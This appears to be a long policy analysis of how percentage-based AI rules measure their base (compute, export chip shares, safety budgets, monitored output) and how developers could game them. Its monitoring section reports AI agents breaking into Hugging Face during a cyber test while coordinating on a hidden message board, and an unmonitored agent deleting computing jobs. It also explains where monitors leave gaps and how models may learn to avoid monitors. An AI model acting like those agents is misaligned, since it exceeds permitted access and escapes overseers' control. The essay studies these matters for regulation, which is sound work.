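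The TPP formula doesn't include memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but larger and faster memory, which matters a great deal for running big models. A base measured in TPP would count the two chips equally.

### What the laws count as training

The thresholds in current AI laws count training operations, but they differ in which operations they include. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. New York's amended act is largely modelled on SB 53. In the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, training compute covers everything meant to improve a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

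Synthetic data is training material generated by another model, so producing it is inference done for the purpose of training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on training a model and another 3 × 10^25 on generating data for it. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's text doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is 8 × 10^25, below the state's 10^26 threshold.

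The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate total training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reached. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak, this gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The other multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 400 billion weights and 13 trillion tokens, this also gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

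The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. That is accurate enough for a threshold, because few models will be close to it, but it would be far too imprecise for a percentage. A developer with equal amounts of compliant and non-compliant compute could overestimate the first by 30 percent, underestimate the second by 30 percent, and report a compliant share of 65 percent instead of 50.

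These definitions also cover only one model's compute at a time. A percentage rule would need a total for the whole company, and would have to specify whether to count failed runs and small experiments that never become part of a released model. If the rule excluded them, a developer could leave non-compliant compute out of the total by classifying it as a failed run or an experiment.

### Where cloud companies could put their chips

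In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with generous exceptions for the United States and 18 close partners such as Japan and Germany. A cloud company from one of these 19 countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere except China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

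In return, the company had to keep most of its computing capacity in the 19 countries. Press accounts often summarised the limits as 50, 75 and 7 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) confirms all three, although it states the 75 percent as a maximum of 25 percent outside the 19 countries. The last column applies each limit to a US company that owns capacity equal to a million H100s.

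| Limit | Applies to | Most the company could install there |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent outside the 19 countries | All approved companies | 250,000 |
| 7 percent in any single country outside the 19 | All approved companies | 70,000 |
| 50 percent outside the United States | US companies only | 500,000 |

The base was the combined TPP of all the controlled chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned anywhere in the world. Under the framework, rented chips counted toward their owner's base, so attribution was clear.

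The rule covered sister companies less clearly. Elsewhere, its definition of a private company expressly includes "other subsidiaries of the same parent", but the text on the limits mentions only subsidiaries and parents. Under a literal reading, a company could have left a sister company's foreign chips out of its own total, though the sister would still have needed its own permission to receive them.

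Idle chips counted too. Companies had to report chips they had lost, broken or sold, but the limits did not require the remaining chips to be switched on. Under the 25 percent limit, every three H100s at home allowed one more abroad. An H100 has about 3.2 times the TPP of its predecessor, the A100, which was also a controlled chip, so ten unused A100s stored in Texas would also have allowed one more H100 abroad.

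For US companies, the framework measured the 50 percent limit on two reporting dates, 1 February and 1 August. Measuring on single days can be a serious weakness, but it probably mattered less here because a company with this approval had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

### A limit that grows with the company

A company with 300,000 of its million H100s outside the 19 countries would have been over the 25 percent limit. To comply, it could have moved 50,000 of those chips into the 19 countries or installed another 200,000 there. The second option isn't obviously a trick, even though it enlarges the denominator. The government wanted most of the world's AI capacity in the United States and partner countries, and new data centres there would have served that aim directly.

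Padding did not address the government's other concern, the size of the clusters in riskier countries. The framework offered a second kind of approval that covered one country at a time and was also open to companies from outside the 19. These companies faced a fixed limit, in TPP, on what they could install in each country. The table converts the limits into H100s and compares them with 7 percent of the compute of a hypothetical company that owns a million H100s at the end of 2025 and triples its capacity every year.

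| End of | 7 percent of the growing company | Fixed limit per company and country |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 210,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 630,000 | 320,000 |

BIS set the fixed limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, according to the Federal Register. The 7 percent limit was not tied to that forecast. By the end of 2027, the growing company could have built, in a single country, a cluster twice as large as the fixed limit allowed.

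As a safeguard beyond the percentage requirement, approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the 19 countries. They could fine-tune such models there if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations, a test similar in form to the EU's one-third test for modified models.

### Oracle's objections and the government's case

Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, attacked the framework on the company's blog in January 2025. He argued that it would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand it to Chinese competitors. He also objected that the government was regulating ordinary commercial cloud computing around the world to control a few dangerous uses.

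Oracle had a commercial interest in this, and the 80 percent figure is hard to take literally. Approved companies could still have built abroad, and chip sales within the 19 countries would have continued with few restrictions. But a percentage limit favours large companies. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia, say, while a competitor ten times its size could have put 70,000 there. Only the larger company could have built a customer a cluster of 20,000 there under this kind of approval. Carmakers with few models had a similar problem under vehicle phase-ins, and regulators gave them some relief. The framework's limits included no such relief for smaller cloud companies, although they could have applied for approval one country at a time.

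The government's main argument was that controlling only direct exports to China left a gap, because Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS also wanted the largest clusters in countries where theft and misuse were less likely, and expected a slower spread to give developers time to understand each generation of models and build safeguards. It pointed out that customers everywhere could still use American models over the internet.

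These arguments justify having some limit, but not why it should be 25 percent rather than 15 or 35. They also support a fixed limit at least as well as a percentage, since a thief cares about the models and chips at one site, not how many chips the owner has in other countries. The percentage makes more sense as industrial policy, because it would have kept companies investing at home as they expanded, without BIS having to revise a number every year.

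The framework was never really tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The agency said the framework would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries outside the favoured group, and promised a replacement. BIS seems to have taken much longer to formally remove the old text. A copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still included the framework's instructions for adding up TPP.

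### Half of American shipments

The Trump administration introduced its own ratio in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against exporting the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions, one of which caps exports at half of US shipments.

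A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well behind the best American chips. Nvidia's B300 has 3.54 times the H200's TPP, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. But the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China before the change.

The rule contains two versions of the cap. One is in the preamble, which explains the rule, and the other is in the certification exporters must provide.

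| | Preamble | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Shipments of the product | Combined TPP |
| Chips it compares | The same product | The "same advanced computing commodities" as in the application |
| Period | Not stated | From the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application |

Counting units or TPP gives the same result for a single type of chip, because every H200, for example, has the same TPP. The choice could matter a lot if one application covered two types. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025, about 2 million of which were H200s. If 85 percent of each type went to US customers, they received about 1.96 million H100s and 1.7 million H200s. Nvidia could then send China 850,000 H200s if the limit were half of the US H200s, but 1.83 million if it were half of the combined TPP, which is more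 H200s than it had sold in the United States.

BIS probably wouldn't accept this reading. The certification identifies chips by their memory as well as their TPP, which separates the H100 from the H200, and the preamble compares each product with itself. But the operative text is the certification, which uses the plural throughout and could have ruled out pooling with one more sentence.

The certification also leaves unclear whose shipments count. If Nvidia and a distributor both applied to export H200s, each could cite the same American sales. The sensible interpretation is that everyone's exports to China count against one shared total, but then the distributor would have to provide evidence about sales it didn't make.

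### Where the 850,000 comes from

CNAS obtained its figure of up to 850,000 H200s by multiplying 2 million by 85 percent and then by half. Both inputs are rough. CNAS estimated the 2 million by splitting the sales of a whole generation of chips according to when the H200 became available. The 85 percent comes from a survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, in which the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power and other countries except China had 11.5 percent. American buyers' share of H200s may have been different, and each ten-percentage-point difference would change the cap by 100,000 chips.

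Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS estimates that Chinese factories will produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026, so the cap would permit more than twice that amount. If the government allowed every chip type the rule covers, the total could reach 2.3 million.

The cumulative base is the main reason the cap is so high. American customers began switching to newer chips in early 2025, and their cumulative purchases of H200s have hardly grown since. If they buy 100,000 in 2026, a cap based on that year's sales would allow exports of 50,000 chips to China, and reaching 850,000 at that rate would take 17 years. The cumulative cap allows all 850,000 at once because it also counts the chips Americans bought when the H200 was new.

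This gives the exporter the most freedom when the chip has become less useful at home. The government may have intended that. If the goal is to sell China only what Americans no longer want, a cumulative base works quite well, and a company can't inflate it by choosing a favourable year. A cumulative cap also doesn't renew. Once China has bought 850,000 H200s, it can buy another only after Americans buy two more.

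That last condition creates an incentive to pad US sales. If Nvidia could earn an extra $10,000 on each chip it sold in China, it would be worth discounting two H200s in the US by up to $5,000 each to qualify for one more sale in China. These discounts would not break the rule.

The cap compares old chips with old chips and ignores everything newer, so it doesn't keep China's total capacity at or below half of America's. CNAS notes that if US computing power keeps tripling every year while exports stay fixed, the American lead will grow. But if the government later applied the same formula to newer chips, China's allowance would also grow with American purchases of those chips.

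The limit is not a firm ceiling either. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, since the government can change it or approve exports above the limit. CNAS also doubts another condition, that exports must not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The H200 competes with newer chips for the same production lines and memory, and suppliers of both had already sold more than they could make.

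Actual exports seem to have been far below the cap, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. In January 2026, CNAS reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted to enter, and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. In August, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast for the following quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). The forecast doesn't rule out small shipments, but 850,000 chips would have been worth many billions of dollars. So far, China's reluctance to buy has affected exports more than the base of the American ratio has.

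### A third of the research budget

Spending is the remaining candidate for a base. The best-known proposal to use it is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The appeal included no rising steps or penalties. Unlike OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which applied to a fixed historical amount of compute, it applied to current budgets.

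They described this one-third share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. But if a budget covers only safety and capabilities, spending one third on safety leaves two thirds for capabilities, or twice as much. The two could be equal only if the remaining third went to something else.

The proposal gives a reasonable idea of what safety research includes, such as making models honest, understanding how they work internally and testing them for dangerous abilities. It doesn't contain accounting rules, and an appeal in a scientific journal hardly needs them. A law would. Take a hypothetical developer with this yearly budget:

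| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Research on controlling and understanding models | $150 million |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $50 million |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $300 million |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $100 million |
| All other research and training | $1,400 million |
| New data centres | $3,000 million |

The first two items are clearly safety research. The third is harder to classify, because a model that follows instructions is both safer and much easier to sell. Security protects the public from thieves, but a company would pay for some of it anyway to protect its own property. Data centres may count as research and development or as capital investment, depending on how the company keeps its accounts.

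| What counts as safety | What counts in the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| First two items | Everything, including data centres | 4 percent |
| First two items | Everything except data centres | 10 percent |
| First four items | Everything except data centres | 30 percent |
| First four items | The same, after moving $200 million of research to "product engineering" | 33 percent |

The developer can raise its safety share from 4 percent to a third without hiring any safety researchers. Changing the denominator multiplies the share by two and a half between the first two rows, and changing the definition of safety then triples it. A parent company that runs its own cloud could raise the share further by charging the safety team more for the same computing time.

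Even honest accounting would measure only effort. An expensive safety project can fail, and a cheap one can produce a method that every developer adopts. The same is true of most research funding, but governments still set budgets because they can't buy discoveries directly. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were responding to what they saw as far too little spending on safety, and even a crude target could help raise it.

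A developer could also meet the target by withholding. If it spends $600 million on safety under the broad definition, cutting other research from $1,400 million to $1,200 million would raise the safety share to one third. This would slow the development of more capable models, which many people who worry about AI safety would consider a gain, whereas a similar reduction under vehicle rules looks like evasion.

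## Counting output

Output is the natural base for a duty to monitor or label what AI models produce, since compute, chips and spending measure only inputs. A legislature could count tokens, requests (single calls to a model), sessions (all the requests in one conversation or job) or completed tasks. It could also count users or revenue, which track output less directly.

A hypothetical developer has two products. It monitors its chat service for dangerous behaviour, but not its coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs code by itself. The table shows one day's use of both products.

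| Base | Chat service (monitored) | Coding agent (not monitored) | Monitored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 0.5 million | 95 percent |
| Sessions | 15 million | 1 million | 94 percent |
| Completed tasks | 9 million | 0.75 million | 92 percent |
| Requests | 100 million | 50 million | 67 percent |
| Revenue | $2 million | $3 million | 40 percent |
| Tokens | 50 billion | 150 billion | 25 percent |

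The developer would pass a 75 percent requirement on the first three measures and fail it on the others. Its agent has few users, but it calls the model 50 times per session and produces six times as many tokens per call as the chat service.

Completed tasks come closest to what customers want, but the developer would usually be the one judging whether a task is complete. Revenue leaves out free use, and if the developer sells both products in one subscription, it has to decide how much of the price belongs to each. One person can open several accounts, which inflates the number of users. The number of sessions depends on how long a pause the developer treats as the end of a session.

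Counting by session has one advantage for monitoring, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. If a monitor misses 2 percent of requests at random, it covers every request in only 36 percent of 50-request sessions (0.98 to the power of 50), so 98 percent coverage of requests would be much less reassuring than it sounds.

### What belongs in the total

Even after a legislature has chosen to count tokens or requests, the developer can change the total through technical choices. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of them. Many models also reason before they answer. OpenAI says its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought, and the user may see little or none of it.

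A cached answer is a stored answer that the developer sends again without running the model. It counts as a request but generates no new tokens. A retry happens when software resends a failed request, which adds requests and often tokens without adding a task. Automated traffic comes from programs, including the developer's own tests. The table applies each of these to the developer above.

| Choice | Base | Share before | Share after |
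|---|---|---|---|
| Give the chat model a tokenizer that produces 30 percent more tokens | Tokens | 25 percent | 30 percent |
| Leave out hidden reasoning, if it makes up 120 billion of the agent's tokens | Tokens | 25 percent | 63 percent |
| Leave out cached answers, if the chat service sends 40 million | Requests | 67 percent | 55 percent |
| Leave out retries, if they make up half of the agent's requests | Requests | 67 percent | 80 percent |
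| Have a script send the chat service 50 million more requests | Requests | 67 percent | 75 percent |

The last row is the padding described earlier, using output that costs little to generate. The others are harder to call manipulation because the right treatment depends on the duty. A monitoring rule should count hidden reasoning because monitors often find signs of trouble there. A cached image may not need a second safety check, but every copy that reaches a customer needs its label. Retries matter when an agent resends a command that deletes files, even if they otherwise look like noise.

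A legislature could avoid the tokenizer problem by counting characters, although that works only for text. It could also publish a fixed tokenizer for reporting, which companies would apply to their stored text.

### Much more code, slightly more software

A deeper problem with output counts than these definitions is that activity can grow enormously without producing much that anyone uses. The best evidence comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used the company's AI coding tools.

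The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not. Because many programmers use AI privately, a comparison group from the same year might have included some of them, so the study used the comparison developers' activity from exactly one year earlier. It also required the comparison developers to have been active on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy. The same method found very small effects for two tools that don't use AI, which suggests that the matching worked reasonably well.

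The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows activity after adopting all three, relative to what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

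| Measure | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. In their model, if 1 percent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a percent, unlimited code would raise that output by only about 26 percent without more human effort.

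The paper also covers four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

The study covers public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for themselves. The release figure also rests on a smaller group, because the method included only developers who had made a release before adopting the tool. For GitHub's autonomous agent, only 7,335 of about 57,000 adopters qualified. The exact ratio between commits and releases is therefore uncertain, but output shrinks at every stage in the table, which a sampling problem at the last stage would not explain.

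Suppose a company's compliant agents serve 1,000 programmers and its non-compliant autocomplete serves another 1,000, and the two groups were equally productive before adopting the tools. If the study's estimates apply and the first group uses all three generations of tools, the compliant products account for 50 percent of users, 54 percent of releases, 67 percent of commits and 84 percent of lines of code. The company would therefore have an incentive to ask the regulator to count lines of code.

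Broader activity figures have similar weaknesses. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports growth on GitHub in 99 percent of 184 economies, but warns that its totals of developers and projects include inactive ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. It also gives simple search counts of those traces, which can include the same project several times. A regulator that counted traces instead of projects would reward companies whose agents leave them most often.

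### What developers monitor

Safety monitoring is expensive, so a developer might reasonably ask to phase it in over several years. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that containing more autonomous models may take substantial computing resources.

In 2026 the largest developers described their monitoring coverage in words, not percentages. OpenAI's statements followed an incident in July, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says its monitoring covers a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the earlier coverage and the current requirement, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the long-term goal. Anthropic's statement is in *Improving our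 alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Statement | Coverage | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the incident | "A significant majority" | Internal use of coding agents |
| OpenAI, current requirement | All | Training by reward and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; for Astra-class models, all other tool use as well |
| OpenAI, goal | All | Every workload in which a model is connected to tools |
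| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Most other forms" | Internal agent use of frontier models, apart from high-risk evaluations and training |

A tool here is anything a model can operate, such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's goal is therefore broad, but it would leave out a model that only writes text, even if the text were instructions for a weapon. Other safeguards may cover that case. The current requirement is narrower and doesn't cover everyday tool use by a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the model is also in the Astra class.

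Before July, OpenAI could have accurately reported a high monitoring figure for its coding agents, but the monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the incident began. OpenAI believes its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That seems likely for this incident, but the company tuned its review methods with hindsight, so they may do less well on new kinds of misbehaviour.

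Anthropic's "most other forms" counts kinds of use, not the amount of use. If nine of ten forms are covered and the tenth accounts for half of all agent activity, the statement is still true. Counting AI models without regard to how many people use them has the same problem.

"Coverage" can also mean different things. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished, but has since built a classifier that can block an action before the model carries it out. A loosely worded rule would count both a transcript that someone might read later and an action that software checks in advance as monitored. The definition of the compliant count should therefore specify how quickly the monitor acts and whether it can block actions.

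Anthropic had named better coverage of internal monitoring as an aim in an earlier risk document. Its August risk report includes a section on unmonitored agents with unrestricted permissions and access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic found out about these agents when one deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

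### Marking AI-generated content

The EU and California already require companies to mark AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same date. It requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text, and applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users.

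Both laws apply to each covered item and set no percentage, although they make some allowance for what is technically feasible. A provider that marks 99 of every 100 images may therefore still have to explain why it didn't mark the remaining one.

The boundaries of these rules still affect what counts. The EU duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so a company has some reason to describe an image generator as an editor. California's threshold depends on the number of users, and it is difficult to decide who counts as a user.

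A provider could also meet a high percentage requirement while leaving a whole type of output unmarked. Suppose it produces 99 million text answers and one million voice recordings a day, and marks only the text. Its coverage is 99 percent, but a fraudster can still get an unmarked voice to imitate somebody's daughter on the telephone. Marks can also disappear when people copy or edit a file. If every image has a mark when it leaves the provider but 40 percent lose it within a week, the marked share is 100 or 60 percent depending on when the regulator measures it.

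### Which one percent?

If a developer monitors 99 percent of a billion requests, ten million remain unmonitored. If those ten million are a random sample, about 1 percent of each kind of request goes unmonitored. But the developer usually decides which systems to connect to the monitor first, and it may leave the most expensive or awkward ones until last. Systems that run long agent sessions are likely to be among them.

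The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes exchanges that took place over eleven months. For a company that handled a billion requests a day, 133 million would be about 0.04 percent of the total for that period, so it could have reported 99.96 percent coverage. Contractors may well be less dangerous than anonymous customers, but the percentage would not show whose requests were left out.

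The Hugging Face incident shows how unevenly risk can be spread. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22 percent) were tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents coordinated the attack on an improvised message board, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there. A monitor that covered only the other 700 tasks would have had 78 percent coverage of the test but included only 7 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more tokens for reasoning. This supports counting tokens rather than requests, because a count of requests gives hours of reasoning the same weight as a question about the weather.

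Risk-weighted coverage tries to correct for such differences. It multiplies the risk in each category by the share covered, adds up the results and divides by the total risk:

Risk-weighted coverage = Σ(risk × coverage) / Σ(risk)

Suppose that 990 million of the same billion requests are customer chats and the other ten million are internal agent runs. The developer monitors all of the chats and none of the runs.

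| Category | Requests | Coverage | Risk per request | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chats | 990 million | 100 percent | 1 | 990 million |
| Internal agent runs | 10 million | 0 percent | 100 | 1,000 million |

Plain coverage is 99 percent, but risk-weighted coverage is 990 divided by 1,990, or about 50 percent. If the developer instead monitored every internal run and skipped ten million chats, plain coverage would still be 99 percent, and risk-weighted coverage would rise to 99.5 percent.

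The weight of 100 has some basis. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. But the finding covers only one kind of misbehaviour on one unusually hard test. For help with making a biological weapon, an anonymous customer is probably more dangerous than an employee, so customer output should get the greater weight. A rule would need either separate weights for separate threats or a way to compare harms as different as stolen passwords and a pandemic.

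The coverage figure then depends on who chooses the weights. The developer's coverage would be 91 percent if the internal runs had a weight of 10, but 9 percent if they had a weight of 1,000. Developers know most about their own systems, but they also have the strongest interest in favorable weights. A regulator could fix the weights by category, but new abilities might make them obsolete before the next revision. Weights based on past incidents would be too low for a category that nobody monitors, because few of its incidents would be recorded.

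Developers could also manipulate the categories. If this developer split each internal run into 50 requests and registered them as ordinary chats with a weight of 1, its risk-weighted coverage would rise from 50 to 66 percent. Doubling the number of monitored chats would also raise it to 66 percent, so weighting makes padding less effective but doesn't stop it. Independent checks could catch some false classifications, but not a badly defined category in the rule itself.

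A simpler design would require full coverage of the most dangerous uses and apply a rising percentage only to the rest. OpenAI's current requirement is partly similar, since it calls for complete monitoring of specified uses by its most capable models. The developer could no longer offset an unmonitored attack by monitoring a million recipes, but it would have a reason to place a model just below the capability threshold.

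### Internal use

If the rule had counted only customer requests, the developer in the example would have reported 100 percent, and its ten million internal runs would not have appeared as a gap. A consumer protection law could easily take this form without anyone intending a loophole, because employees are not consumers.

There are good reasons to treat internal use differently, but they justify designing the monitoring carefully, not leaving internal use out of the count. To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer has to test it without some of the safeguards that customers get. A monitor that only alerts staff need not change the result of such a test. Monitoring can also interfere with training, because a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid creating this incentive.

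California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it doesn't require them to monitor any particular share of that use. The base for a percentage rule would have to include use by employees and contractors, automated research, and use of models that the company never intends to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report, research systems often lack the safeguards that the company applies to its products. A customer-only base would therefore omit some of the least protected activity. It would also have omitted most of what happened in July, when an internal model that no customer had used drove the attack on Hugging Face.

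## Rules and audits that protect the base

The hypothetical developer with four models is a useful test case for safeguards. Its non-compliant frontier model, F, uses 60 of the developer's 100 units of compute a day, while the compliant models M, S1 and S2 use 25, 10 and 5. The developer can meet a 50 percent requirement without making F safer by running S2 more than needed, relabelling half of F's compute as research, or transferring F to a sister company.

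The table tests each move against one safeguard at a time, assuming that last year's total was also 100 units.

| Safeguard | Add 20 units of S2 | Relabel 30 units of F | Move F to a sister company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes (50 percent) | Passes (57 percent) | Passes (100 percent) |
| Use the larger of this year's and last year's base | Passes (50 percent) | Fails (40 percent) | Fails (40 percent) |
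| Cap non-compliant compute at 50 units | Fails (60 units) | Passes (30 units) | Passes (0 units) |
| Leave S1 and S2 out of both counts as low-risk | Fails (29 percent) | Fails (45 percent) | Passes (100 percent) |
| Count affiliates together | Passes (50 percent) | Passes (57 percent) | Fails (40 percent) |
| Require F to comply fully first | Fails | Fails if the duty covers research | Fails if the duty follows the model |

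### Caps and larger bases

The cap in the table is half of last year's total. Padding doesn't help the developer meet it, because F's 60 units remain however much work the developer gives S2. The FAA's base level test for noisy aircraft worked similarly.

But a cap makes relabelling easier. To make up its shortfall of 10, the developer has to relabel 20 of F's units under the percentage rule but only 10 under the cap. A legislature that adopts a cap to stop padding should therefore expect more relabelling.

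Like the FAA's test, a cap based on last year's compute is very strict for a growing company. A new company would have a cap of zero unless the law gave it a separate schedule.

Using the larger of this year's and last year's bases only temporarily stops a developer from shrinking its base. If it relabels 30 units this year, last year's 100 units still count and its share stays at 40 percent. Next year, both bases are 70 units and its share rises to 57 percent. If the requirement stays at 50 percent, a three-year average would keep the developer from passing until the third year.

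Growth weakens this safeguard too. If all four models triple their compute, the developer has 120 compliant units out of 300. It can then relabel 60 of F's 180 units and pass with 120 out of 240, and the old base of 100 is too small to prevent this.

### Definitions, affiliates and designations

A law could stop relabelling directly by counting compute as research only if nobody outside the company receives the output. The developer then couldn't exclude compute that serves paying customers by signing them up for a "research partnership". It could still exclude F's genuine experiments, even though a thief can steal F from a research server as easily as from any other. Including research in the base would close that gap.

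Definitions also become outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several questions about training compute that a law would have to settle. One is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Another is whether all the compute that runs a model is also training compute if the model keeps learning after its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its threshold.

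This is good advice for a threshold but awkward for a phase-in, because a new metric makes this year's percentage impossible to compare with last year's. A legislature could change the definitions only between steps. Companies would then recalculate the previous year's figures under the new definitions.

If a sister company holds F, counting affiliates together brings it back into the base. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, even through intermediaries. Illinois uses this definition only to add up revenue, but a percentage rule could use it to add up compute.

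Affiliation rules don't cover a sale to an unrelated company. If the developer sold F to a firm too small for the law to cover, the developer's share would rise to 100 percent while F kept running. To prevent this, the law would have to transfer the duty to the model's new owner.

Refusing credit for low-risk units makes padding take more compute but doesn't prevent it. With S1 and S2 out of both counts, the developer could still reach 60 out of 120 by giving M another 35 units of work, nearly twice the compute it needed when S2 counted. It could also pass by relabelling 35 of F's units instead of 20. And the regulator would have to define "low-risk", which would give developers a reason to build a cheap model just above the threshold.

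Irrevocable designation stops a developer from withdrawing units from its compliance claim after they are found faulty. Suppose the developer secures the servers behind 15 of F's units, which brings its compliant total to 55, and an inspector finds that four of the 15 are faulty. The developer could withdraw those four from its claim and pass with 51. If it can't withdraw them, as carmakers can't withdraw a designated vehicle, the four faulty units are violations in their own right.

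Extending this from vehicles to AI is an inference, and it works better for servers than for models. A car stays much as the factory built it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how a new tool, a looser filter or a different safety classifier can change an AI system's risk while its weights stay the same. A designation would therefore have to cover the whole configuration. The developer can't withdraw it at will, but it should lapse when the developer materially changes the system.

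Publishing totals beside the percentage doesn't stop any of the moves, but it makes some of them visible. If the developer reports only that it reached 50 percent, nobody can tell how. If it reports that compliant compute rose from 40 to 60 units while non-compliant compute stayed at 60, readers can see that F is used as much as before. Publishing the excluded compute as well would reveal a sudden 30 units of "research". Developers would object that publishing these totals reveals their capacity to competitors. A regulator could receive the figures in confidence, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

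Together, a cap, a count of all affiliates and a base that includes research would block all three moves in the table, but they would not stop a developer from submitting false figures.

### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor can test the compliant count by inspecting a sample of the units that a developer claims are compliant. The base is harder to verify, because a sample from the developer's list can't show what the developer left off it.

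The auditor would start with a complete inventory of models. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor approves the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. A developer may have saved versions from different points in training, internal research models, previews for business partners and special versions for single customers. It may also have sent weights to a data centre that a customer controls, and so might have no logs of their use.

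Compute and billing records can show whether the inventory leaves something out. A cloud company's bill shows how much capacity the developer rented, and the developer can't easily alter it, but it doesn't show which model was running. The logs do, but the developer produces them itself. The auditor therefore has to check the inventory, bills and logs against each other.

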